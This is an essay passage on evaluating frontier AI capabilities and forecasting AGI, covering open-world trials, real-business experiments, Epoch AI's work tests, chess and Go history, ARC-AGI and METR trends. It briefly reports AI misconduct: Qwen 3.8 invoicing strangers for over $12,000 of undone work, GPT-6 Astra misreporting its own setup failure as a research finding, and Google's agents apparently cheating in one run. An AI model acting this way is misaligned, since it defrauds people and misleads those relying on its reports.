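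Sayash Kapoor and colleagues propose adding "open-world evaluations," in which researchers give an AI system a long, messy real-world task, run it once or a few times, and study the record of what the system did. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay in Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, introduced CRUX, a group of 17 researchers that will run such trials.

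In the group's first trial, an AI agent had to build a breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. A coding benchmark would test only the building, but publishing also requires filling in forms, meeting Apple's rules and passing its review. According to daily.dev's *Open world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the agent did all this with almost no help and only two errors, at a cost of about $1,000. 4o4-ai's summary of the same essay gives roughly $25 in "task costs", so the two figures probably count different things.

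One success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do a task, but it is weak evidence of how often AI would succeed. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten still has a 10% chance of succeeding in a single trial. Researchers would need ten successes in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 74%. Ten attempts at $1,000 each would cost $10,000, and someone would have to read ten long records. The attempts also would not be true repeats, because Apple's reviewers might treat the tenth breathing app from the same source as spam.

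With so few runs, a trial's value depends heavily on how fully the researchers report it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, showed what they expect when they examined a claim by Google that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt:

| What they wanted to know | What Google reported |
|---|---|
| The instructions | A "single prompt" that grew to many thousands of lines, which Google did not release |
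| Human help | No guidance or corrections in the final run, but no definition of what counted as help |
| Earlier attempts | One run in which the agents appeared to cheat, but no total |
| Copying | A remark that similar systems are easy to find online, but no check for copied code |
| Code and logs | A short video |
| Cost | $916.92, for 2.6 billion tokens |

These gaps matter for the argument about new problems. Simple operating systems are common student projects, so the agents may have relied on patterns in their training data even if they copied nothing directly. The harness gave agents specialized roles, and Google may have tuned it to this one task. Kapoor and Narayanan still count the result as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That ability is important but different from the ability to create a new kind of software.

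### Fifteen real businesses

Profit is a clear measure of a business's success, but nobody can say in advance which steps will lead to it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each had to think up and run five real businesses. Each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The models got no human help. They could not contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

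All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales in each business | Loss in each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $18, $30, $81, $254, $64 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4, 0, 1, 2, 4 | $177, $95, $104, $503, $134 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | $303, $130, $273, $311, $265 | $256 |

Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and came second, while GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and came first. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra had worked out that doing nothing would be most profitable, and Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. But an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at business.

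The sample is also small. Claude's average depends heavily on one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, which lost $503. The $113 gap between Astra's average and Claude's has a standard error of about $88, so another five businesses for each could plausibly reverse their order.

Models do much better in a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, and GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the winner above, finished with an average of about $15,500. The designers had already decided the kind of business and how customers would behave, while models in the real trial had to find something that strangers wanted to buy. The benchmark may miss that problem.

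The contrast is weaker than it looks, though, because a simulated year gives a business much longer to recover its costs than 77 hours does, and many people with $1,000 and three days would lose money too. Failure under these conditions would be strong evidence that the AI lacks an ability only if a fair number of people succeeded under the same rules.

A similar trial shows why researchers need to read the records. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for over $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if some recipients had paid, a score based on revenue would have counted the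 fraud as a success.

Real customers can also do things that the designers of a simulation would not think of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that when a Claude model ran a shop in the company's office, employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Ordinary office work allows closer comparisons because employees already know what an acceptable result looks like. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* presents this as a method others could copy by choosing tasks that people do regularly, judging the results by hand and repeating the exercise as models improve.

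Epoch AI ran a larger version in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and got one attempt at each task, without help.

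In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored models' work against a rubric of what they would expect from a human employee. A model that met every item on a task could take over that task. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. The models may have met the easier items, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if it had come from a person.

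Some of the mistakes would have been hard for an automatic grader to detect. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where the human designer had drawn a simple one.

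The next round, in November, included two models that roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

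The 17-point gap suggests that hand-graded work reveals differences that a general index averages away, but it is not conclusive because results from so few tasks are noisy. If there are 11 tasks and a model's score typically varies by 20 points from one to the next, the gap between two models' averages has a standard error of up to about 8.5 points, or half the observed gap.

How the models rank may also depend on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. The gap in Epoch AI's trial is therefore better evidence of which model suits Epoch AI's work than of which is more general.

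### Research taste

The weakness Epoch AI found in designing research concerns what researchers call "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure it, defines it to include the ability to design experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and to interpret ambiguous results. Researchers with good taste learn more from the same amount of computing power because they run the right experiments.

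Models also do worse than people at judging research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree on 77%. The result dates from August 2026, so newer models may do better.

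The results of the three trials are compatible if models are good at working through problems that give them feedback on their attempts, but worse at judging what is worth doing or whether finished work is good. That would fit the ARC Prize Foundation's view that exact feedback helps make a field open to automation. However, the trials used different models and tasks, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

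### Problems that grow as people solve them

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur and co-author of Kapoor and colleagues' paper, argues that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Progress on such problems can therefore be rapid even when much work remains.

Suppose a job appears to have 10 parts. One model can do 2 of them and a later model can do 8, so the job looks 80% automated. But once the later model gets this far, its users notice 20 more parts that earlier failures had hidden. The later model can therefore do 8 of 30 parts, or 27%. That is still a real gain over the earlier model, which could do only 2 of the 30, but 22 parts remain instead of the 2 that were expected.

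GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is an example of how this can happen. When models could not set up an experiment at all, nobody could observe whether they would notice that a bad setting had spoiled the results. The businesses are another example. A model that can't build a website or take payments never gets far enough for lack of demand to be the problem.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on a test with 91 tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Claude Fable 5, which ranked first, fully solved just 3% of the tasks.

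Newman's argument has force only if the hidden parts of a job tend to be harder than the visible ones, or of a different kind. Otherwise, the improvement that took a model from two parts to eight could also enable it to do most of the hidden ones before anyone had listed them, and they wouldn't slow progress. One reason to expect the hidden parts to be harder or different is that people usually notice and write down the parts that are easy to describe, which are also the easiest to train a model on.

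### Whether ordinary improvement is enough

A critic of Newman could reply that the failures have mundane causes. Models may be unreliable, forget what they learned earlier or work in a poor harness, and developers are steadily reducing all three problems. For example, changing two memory settings nearly tripled one model's score on the public set of ARC games.

Results on freelance work give the reply some support. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional did. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects when the index came out, and later accepted 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that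 these results were eight months apart and describes the new harness (the software that runs the agents), which let agents operate more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours on each project. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would.

The harness can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.8 also had a stronger harness and reached only 8.3%. A better harness might have prevented many of the original failures. A reader commented under Hong and colleagues' article that 35.7% of them were incomplete or malformed files, but that 45.6% were work below a professional standard. The second agent may not help much with substandard work if models tend to prefer their own output to better human work, as Epoch AI found.

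Long tasks also seem to be less of an obstacle than they were. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game that requires long stretches of play without help. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game's goal is fixed, though, so these results are better evidence about persistence than about judgment.

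Unreliability could explain much of Epoch AI's results. Suppose each task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten in about 14% of attempts. With one attempt at each of 11 tasks, it would have about a 20% chance of passing none of them. So the best model may already have been able to do some of the tasks occasionally, even though no model met the employee standard on any of them.

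Repeated attempts would help to distinguish the two explanations. A model that lacked an ability would keep missing the same requirements, while an unreliable model would miss different ones each time and, with five attempts at each task, would fully pass about half of the tasks at least once. The recurring faults that Epoch AI lists suggest that the models lack some abilities the research tasks require, such as recognizing which finding matters. Trials like this seldom include repeated attempts because five attempts by six models at 11 tasks would produce 330 pieces of work to grade by hand.

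Newman's argument also needs a test it could fail, because one can call almost any new failure a previously unseen part of the problem. Epoch AI has one small counterexample. It removed basic chart-making from its trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. At least on that task, meeting the standard was enough to make the model useful. A tougher test would be to list the requirements for an entire job now, wait until a model meets them all, and count how many more the employer has to add.

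## Forecasts that tied general AI to particular tasks

Researchers have long forecast AI by listing requirements and waiting for a machine to meet them. They did this with chess in the 1950s, so some of the forecasts are old enough to check.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing one of the first chess programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The same year Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed AI forecasts. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the two also expected machines, "in a visible future", to handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

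The date was wrong by 29 years. It was a worse mistake to think that a chess champion would have something like a general intellect, as the design of Deep Blue shows. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the machine they built, which had 480 chips designed for chess. Each contained an 8 by 8 array of circuits that was in effect a silicon chessboard, and could judge a position using about 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second.

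Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996. Before the rematch, the team decided that the program's search was good enough and spent most of their time improving how it evaluated positions. Some new features addressed problems from the 1996 games. Grandmasters helped choose Deep Blue's openings and played against it to find weaknesses, as Murray Campbell explains in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*.

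Very little of this work would help a machine do anything except play chess. Campbell made the same point in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, and said the more interesting result was that there is more than one way to approach a complex problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had in effect assumed there was only one, and so treated the chance that a machine without general intelligence would win at chess as close to zero.

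Another of the ten-year forecasts from 1958 was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, though nobody said then what "important" meant. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem isn't important enough, the forecast took about thirty years longer to come true.

### Go and its successors

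AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this came a decade before many experts thought possible. A show of hands at a June 2012 conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth gives his claim some support. A moderator asked an audience full of eminent computer scientists when computers would beat the best Go players. Only one person chose less than ten years, though the question was confusing and some people who chose "ten years" may have meant "within ten years".

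People who followed Go programs closely made better forecasts. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that the programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a handicap of one extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board at the start. In 2012 a leading program was less than five stones behind the best humans, so the trend implied that programs would catch up in about 2017. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011, and his forecast was off by only a year. Shortly before the match with Lee, two forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning.

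The trend on an established task was therefore a good guide to when machines would overtake people at that task. It gave no hint of which method would succeed or whether the method would work elsewhere. The same is true of chess, where Grace found gains of about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. On the Elo scale, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

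points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A program 50 points stronger than last year's version would score about 57% against it, and after eight years of such gains the newest version would score about 91% against the oldest. However high the rating goes, it measures only chess. Grace warned that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate the progress people care about, because whatever is easy to measure may improve faster.

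AlphaGo's successors complicate the idea that game programs are a dead end. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, started with the rules of a game and random play. Its neural network looks at a position and estimates the result, v, and a probability for each move, p. A search uses these estimates to explore promising moves and produces its own, better set of move preferences, π. The program plays against itself, records the actual result, z, and adjusts the network to reduce

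(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty for large weights

The first term in AlphaZero's training loss makes its predictions of a game's result more accurate, and the second brings its initial move probabilities closer to those produced by search. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

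*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a system that doesn't need to be told a game's rules. It turns the board or screen into an internal state, learns to predict how each possible action would change that state and what reward would follow, and uses these predictions to plan. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score. The best system at the end of 2017, the subject of Brundage's forecast, had reached 434%.

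| System | What developers supplied | What one trained copy could play |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, thousands of chess features, an opening library | Chess |
| AlphaGo | Rules, records of human games | Go |
| AlphaZero | Rules | Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) |
| MuZero | A score and a list of possible actions | Any one of the three board games or 57 Atari games |

Over time developers supplied less and less information about the games, so the method became more general. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". But each trained copy still played only one game. MuZero also used about 20 billion frames of play per Atari game, more than ten years at normal speed. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore.

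These programs support the objection that a narrow system can solve a new kind of problem. They also suggest that this is likely when the problem resembles a game, which has a clear winner and which a computer can easily play millions of times. Kasparov made a similar point in IoT World Today's *Knowledge gaps, inaccuracies remain a weak spot for AI* (2022). He called chess, Go and StarCraft closed systems and said that machines could not yet transfer what they learned. Success on a new kind of problem is better evidence of generality if nobody could have built a simulator for the system to practise in.

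### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. This is called the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is famous for saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, told Live Science that programmers in the 1950s saw chess as a good test because clever people, including many programmers, were good at it. By the 1970s, he said, it was clear to them that the techniques behind stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. If Haigh is right, researchers changed their minds about twenty years before Deep Blue won, because of how the programs worked and not because of an embarrassing defeat. That would be a more respectable reason than the one usually given, which is that people want to keep something special for themselves.

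Critics of the argument for new problems say it turns the AI effect into a rule, because a sceptic can demand another new kind of problem after every success. The usual reply is that people should state their goals in advance, as Hassabis did with his 1911 test.

That helps, but Newell, Shaw and Simon did state their goal in advance, and it was a bad one. It also matters which of two claims a person makes about a task:

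- A general AI would be able to do this. Failure shows that a system isn't general, and success shows very little.
- Only a general AI could do this. Success should then settle the matter.

Someone who says only that general AI must be able to play chess, then adds Go, then grid puzzles, hasn't moved the goalposts, because a general system would need to do all three. Moving the goalposts means saying that success at a task would be enough to show general AI, then withdrawing that claim after a machine succeeds. Many arguments about goalposts arise because people say a task is necessary for general AI when they are being careful, but say it is sufficient in headlines.

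Withdrawing the second claim can still be right. The 1958 view implied that a chess champion would be good at other intellectual work, and Deep Blue wasn't. But a person who has twice said "only a general AI could do this" and been wrong both times should be less confident the third time. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for learning from a short record, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next such claim is right after n wrong ones in a row, or 25% after two. This figure is only a starting point, because the rule ignores differences between the tasks. Still, few people who name a new decisive test lower their confidence at all.

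### Lists of milestones

Forecasters can use a list of tasks instead of a single one. The best-known lists come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of these researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events up to 2023 and judged their overall view of the pace of progress "just right".

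The experts predicted fairly well how many milestones AI would reach, but they were poor at predicting which ones would come first. The median expert expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds in about three years, to fold laundry as well as a person in about six and to write a good high-school essay in about ten. According to Asterisk, AI was writing such essays by 2022 but still could not do the other two. Getting the order wrong is a serious weakness if a list is meant to identify the tasks that signal general AI.

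Answers about general AI itself depended heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be close. In the 2016 survey, the dates for a 50% chance were about 2061 for tasks and more than 75 years later for occupations. A larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023 gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in the survey from the year before. Because the gap between the two questions is so wide, neither date is strong evidence of when general AI will arrive, although the move toward earlier dates is probably real.

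Metaculus, a forecasting site, uses a much shorter list for its question about "weakly general AI". A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense
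- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its answers or report on its progress in the game, so that nobody can pass by bundling four specialist programs. This requirement addresses the weakness that Deep Blue exposed. MuZero, for example, would meet none of the requirements.

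GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, above the 600 or so required, and got 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions. The side conditions are harder to assess. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reader could reject nearly every leading model however well it does mathematics. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019. Whether current systems have met the full list therefore depends partly on how strictly one reads conditions written for an earlier kind of AI.

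The limits on SAT exams and hours of play are nevertheless the most interesting parts of the list. Both restrict preparation, so they are meant to test how a system learned as well as what it can do. This is informative because exam scores, though easy to check, are also easy to prepare for, but outsiders would find it hard to check that a system had stayed within the limits.

### The flat line of 2025

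In April 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. One reason was that leading models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which the contributor described as a low bar. Others included simple mistakes in everyday use, cautious expert surveys, slow progress in robotics and the lack of a visible effect on productivity.

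Several readers pointed to fast-rising scores on other tests. The author replied that most measures of language models tracked a narrow skill, as AlphaGo's rating did. That rating had also risen very fast between 2014 and 2017 without bringing AGI any nearer, the author argued, and an impressive graph of Go performance in 2018 would have been no evidence that AI was on the way to automating AI research. By contrast, a chart of GPT models on ARC-AGI-2 "would mostly just be a flat line", the author wrote, listing seven models from GPT-2 to o3-mini, all at 0.0%.

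One critic of the flat line said that the list left out most of the models trained to reason at length, and that o3-mini scored 1.5% on the current leaderboard. Another calculated that the rise from 0.8% for o1 to 4% for o3 in about a year was more than two doublings. The author answered that anything starting near zero can grow quickly for a while, and gave the example of a person who doubles their consumption in a day by eating one sandwich on Monday and two on Tuesday.

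A third critic said that the puzzles' designers had picked tasks that models of the time failed, so low scores a few weeks after release meant little. The author thought the timing shouldn't matter, because if models had to train on such puzzles before they could solve them, that would show that they couldn't generalize.

The critics' most specific prediction was that models might not have "grokked" the puzzles yet and could jump to very high scores in a generation or two, as they had on many other benchmarks. This is close to what happened, as the best score rose from under 5% in the spring of 2025 to 54% that December and 89% six months later.

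The dispute also turned to whether Chollet had changed his claims about what passing the puzzles shows. A critic quoted his 2019 paper, which presented the original puzzles as a way to compare general intelligence in machines and humans. The author quoted Chollet's statement of January 2025 that passing them shows only "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to reason about unfamiliar things. Chollet wrote this a few weeks after o3's high score, so it looks like a retreat. But six months before that score, he had stressed how easy the puzzles were, even for children. The 2019 and 2025 statements can both be true, since a fair comparison between machines and people need not cover much of what people can do, but the 2019 statement encouraged readers to expect more from a pass.

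To the author's credit, they said in advance, in the comments, what different results would mean. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress toward AGI, no high score for several years would show slow progress or none, and even 100% would not show that a system was an AGI. By that standard, the author should now accept that there has been some progress, and that it was faster than the flat line suggested. The forecast remains open for another three years.

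The comparison with Go is also only partly right. AlphaGo's rating measured one skill, but Hassabis argues that the techniques behind AlphaGo were ready for real scientific problems and still inform Google DeepMind's work toward AGI. A method that improves a narrow skill can be useful elsewhere, but a graph of that skill doesn't show whether it is.

### Six research problems instead of benchmarks

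In November 2025 a post on the same forum proposed that people stop using question-and-answer benchmarks to track AGI and follow progress on six basic research problems:

| Problem | What a system would have to do | Example from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Plan tasks that contain other tasks | Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen |
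| Continual learning | Keep learning after training | Models stop learning when developers release them |
| Learning from video | Predict what will happen in a scene | A car approaching a red light |
| Data efficiency | Learn from few examples | AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, needed 971,000 human games and 60,000 years of practice |
| Generalization | Handle what the training data did not cover | MuZero could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th |
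| Reliability | Get things right almost every time | Self-driving cars |

The post claimed that language models had made no progress on any of these and concluded that AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years. It recommended judging progress by reading the research, since a poor measure, such as counting how often people smile to measure happiness, can be worse than none.

The advantage of this approach is that nobody can train a model on "continual learning" the way they can train it on grid puzzles. Its weakness is that two people can look at the same year of research and disagree about whether there was any progress. The MuZero example suggests a more exact version, since a game that a system has never seen is a fair test of generalization. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are very close to being a 58th game, and GPT-6 Astra usually learned them in fewer actions than people needed. Practice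 on similar games may have helped, so the problem of generalization isn't solved, but it is no longer reasonable to say there has been no progress.

Continual learning is harder to judge. The memory system that helped GPT-6 Astra lets it keep what it has worked out during a game, but the model itself does not change. The proposal did not define continual learning, so it is unclear whether this counts as learning or as good note-taking. Anyone using the six problems for forecasting would need to specify beforehand what counts as solving each one.

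### Longer tasks and tasks that AI cannot do at all

The November post also objected to extending any trend without a theory of what drives it. The most widely used trend in recent forecasts is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour for a 50% success rate, and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recent models had improved faster, with a doubling time closer to four months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the two rates give very different dates:

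| Horizon at 50% success | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | December 2026 | March 2026 |
| A working week (40 hours) | April 2028 | December 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | July 2029 | September 2027 |

*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a 2025 talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, used the slower rate and predicted that AI would complete a full day's work in early 2027, or perhaps 2028 for a higher success rate. In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because METR had few tasks that long. By December 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The slower extrapolation was therefore too cautious, and METR was running out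 of hard tasks for its measure.

The success rate matters as much as the task length. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, its chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H), where H is its 50% horizon. With a horizon of eight hours, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. Reaching 80% on an eight-hour day's work would take another 1.6 doublings, or almost a year at the slower rate, which fits the talk's guess of 2028. Reaching 99% would take about six doublings from the same starting point.

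Time horizons measure how far systems have extended something they can already do, mostly software work that a program can grade. Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but that it fails for tasks that AI can't do at all.

Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of current AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be good at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules, shortly before deep learning made writing them out unnecessary for many tasks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images. Later the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that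 AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started with the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating it would pay off in 23% of cases. Erdil considers this calculation reasonable for slightly better language models but not for AI in ten years.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computing is enough for human-level intelligence with the right algorithm. Evolution took at most about 10^45 operations to find that algorithm. AI developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 in total, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by 2030. If the number of operations developers need is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between their total so far and evolution's, the chance of reaching it by 2030 is 3/19 to 3/15, or about 16% to 20%. Erdil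 halves the upper figure to allow for mistakes in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but says other considerations should make it significantly higher.

The estimate doesn't use benchmark scores, so contamination and a poor choice of tasks can't distort it. But it depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search was wasteful and 10^36 operations would be enough, the same calculation from 10^30 gives 3/6, or 50%, before any discount. Erdil's criticism of extrapolation seems stronger than the estimate meant to replace it. The record in Go and in software tasks supports extrapolation within a task, while the forecasts Erdil collects show that it can fail badly across tasks.

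### Forecasts in late 2026

In a 2025 interview with the Limitless Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier that year. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

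In June, Patel had already linked mathematics to other fields. The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), an interview with the mathematics educator, describe mathematics as showing "very concretely, what AI progress in other fields will look like". The episode also discussed reasons to doubt this. Real-world tasks do not fit neatly into the environments where models practise by trial and error, and it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one.

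Patel's forecast uses success on new problems as evidence, and it depends on success in one impressive field extending to all the others, which did not happen with chess. The inference is stronger this time because the systems that prove theorems, unlike Deep Blue, are not limited to one field. But extending their success to AI research would be easier than extending it to "every field", because many AI experiments give a measurable result within days, whereas a lawyer or a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

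Erdil is more cautious. In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI would take another three decades. Erdil's reasons at the time included slow progress in acting independently, common sense and physical tasks, which may be harder to automate than mathematics because evolution spent far longer on them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is a more demanding goal than matching experts, so Erdil's and Patel's forecasts differ partly because they are about different goals. The rest of the difference seems to come from how much each thinks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows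 about AI's ability to do work that people find easy.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and co-author of the formula for universal intelligence, relies less on any particular task. Legg has favoured a date around 2028 since about 2011, originally because of trends in computing power and data. On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "Minimal AGI" Legg means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do, a lower standard than matching the best experts. Legg has kept the same forecast for fifteen years rather than revising it to suit each new result. It can also be checked before the others, at the end of 2027, if people can agree by then on what a typical person can do.
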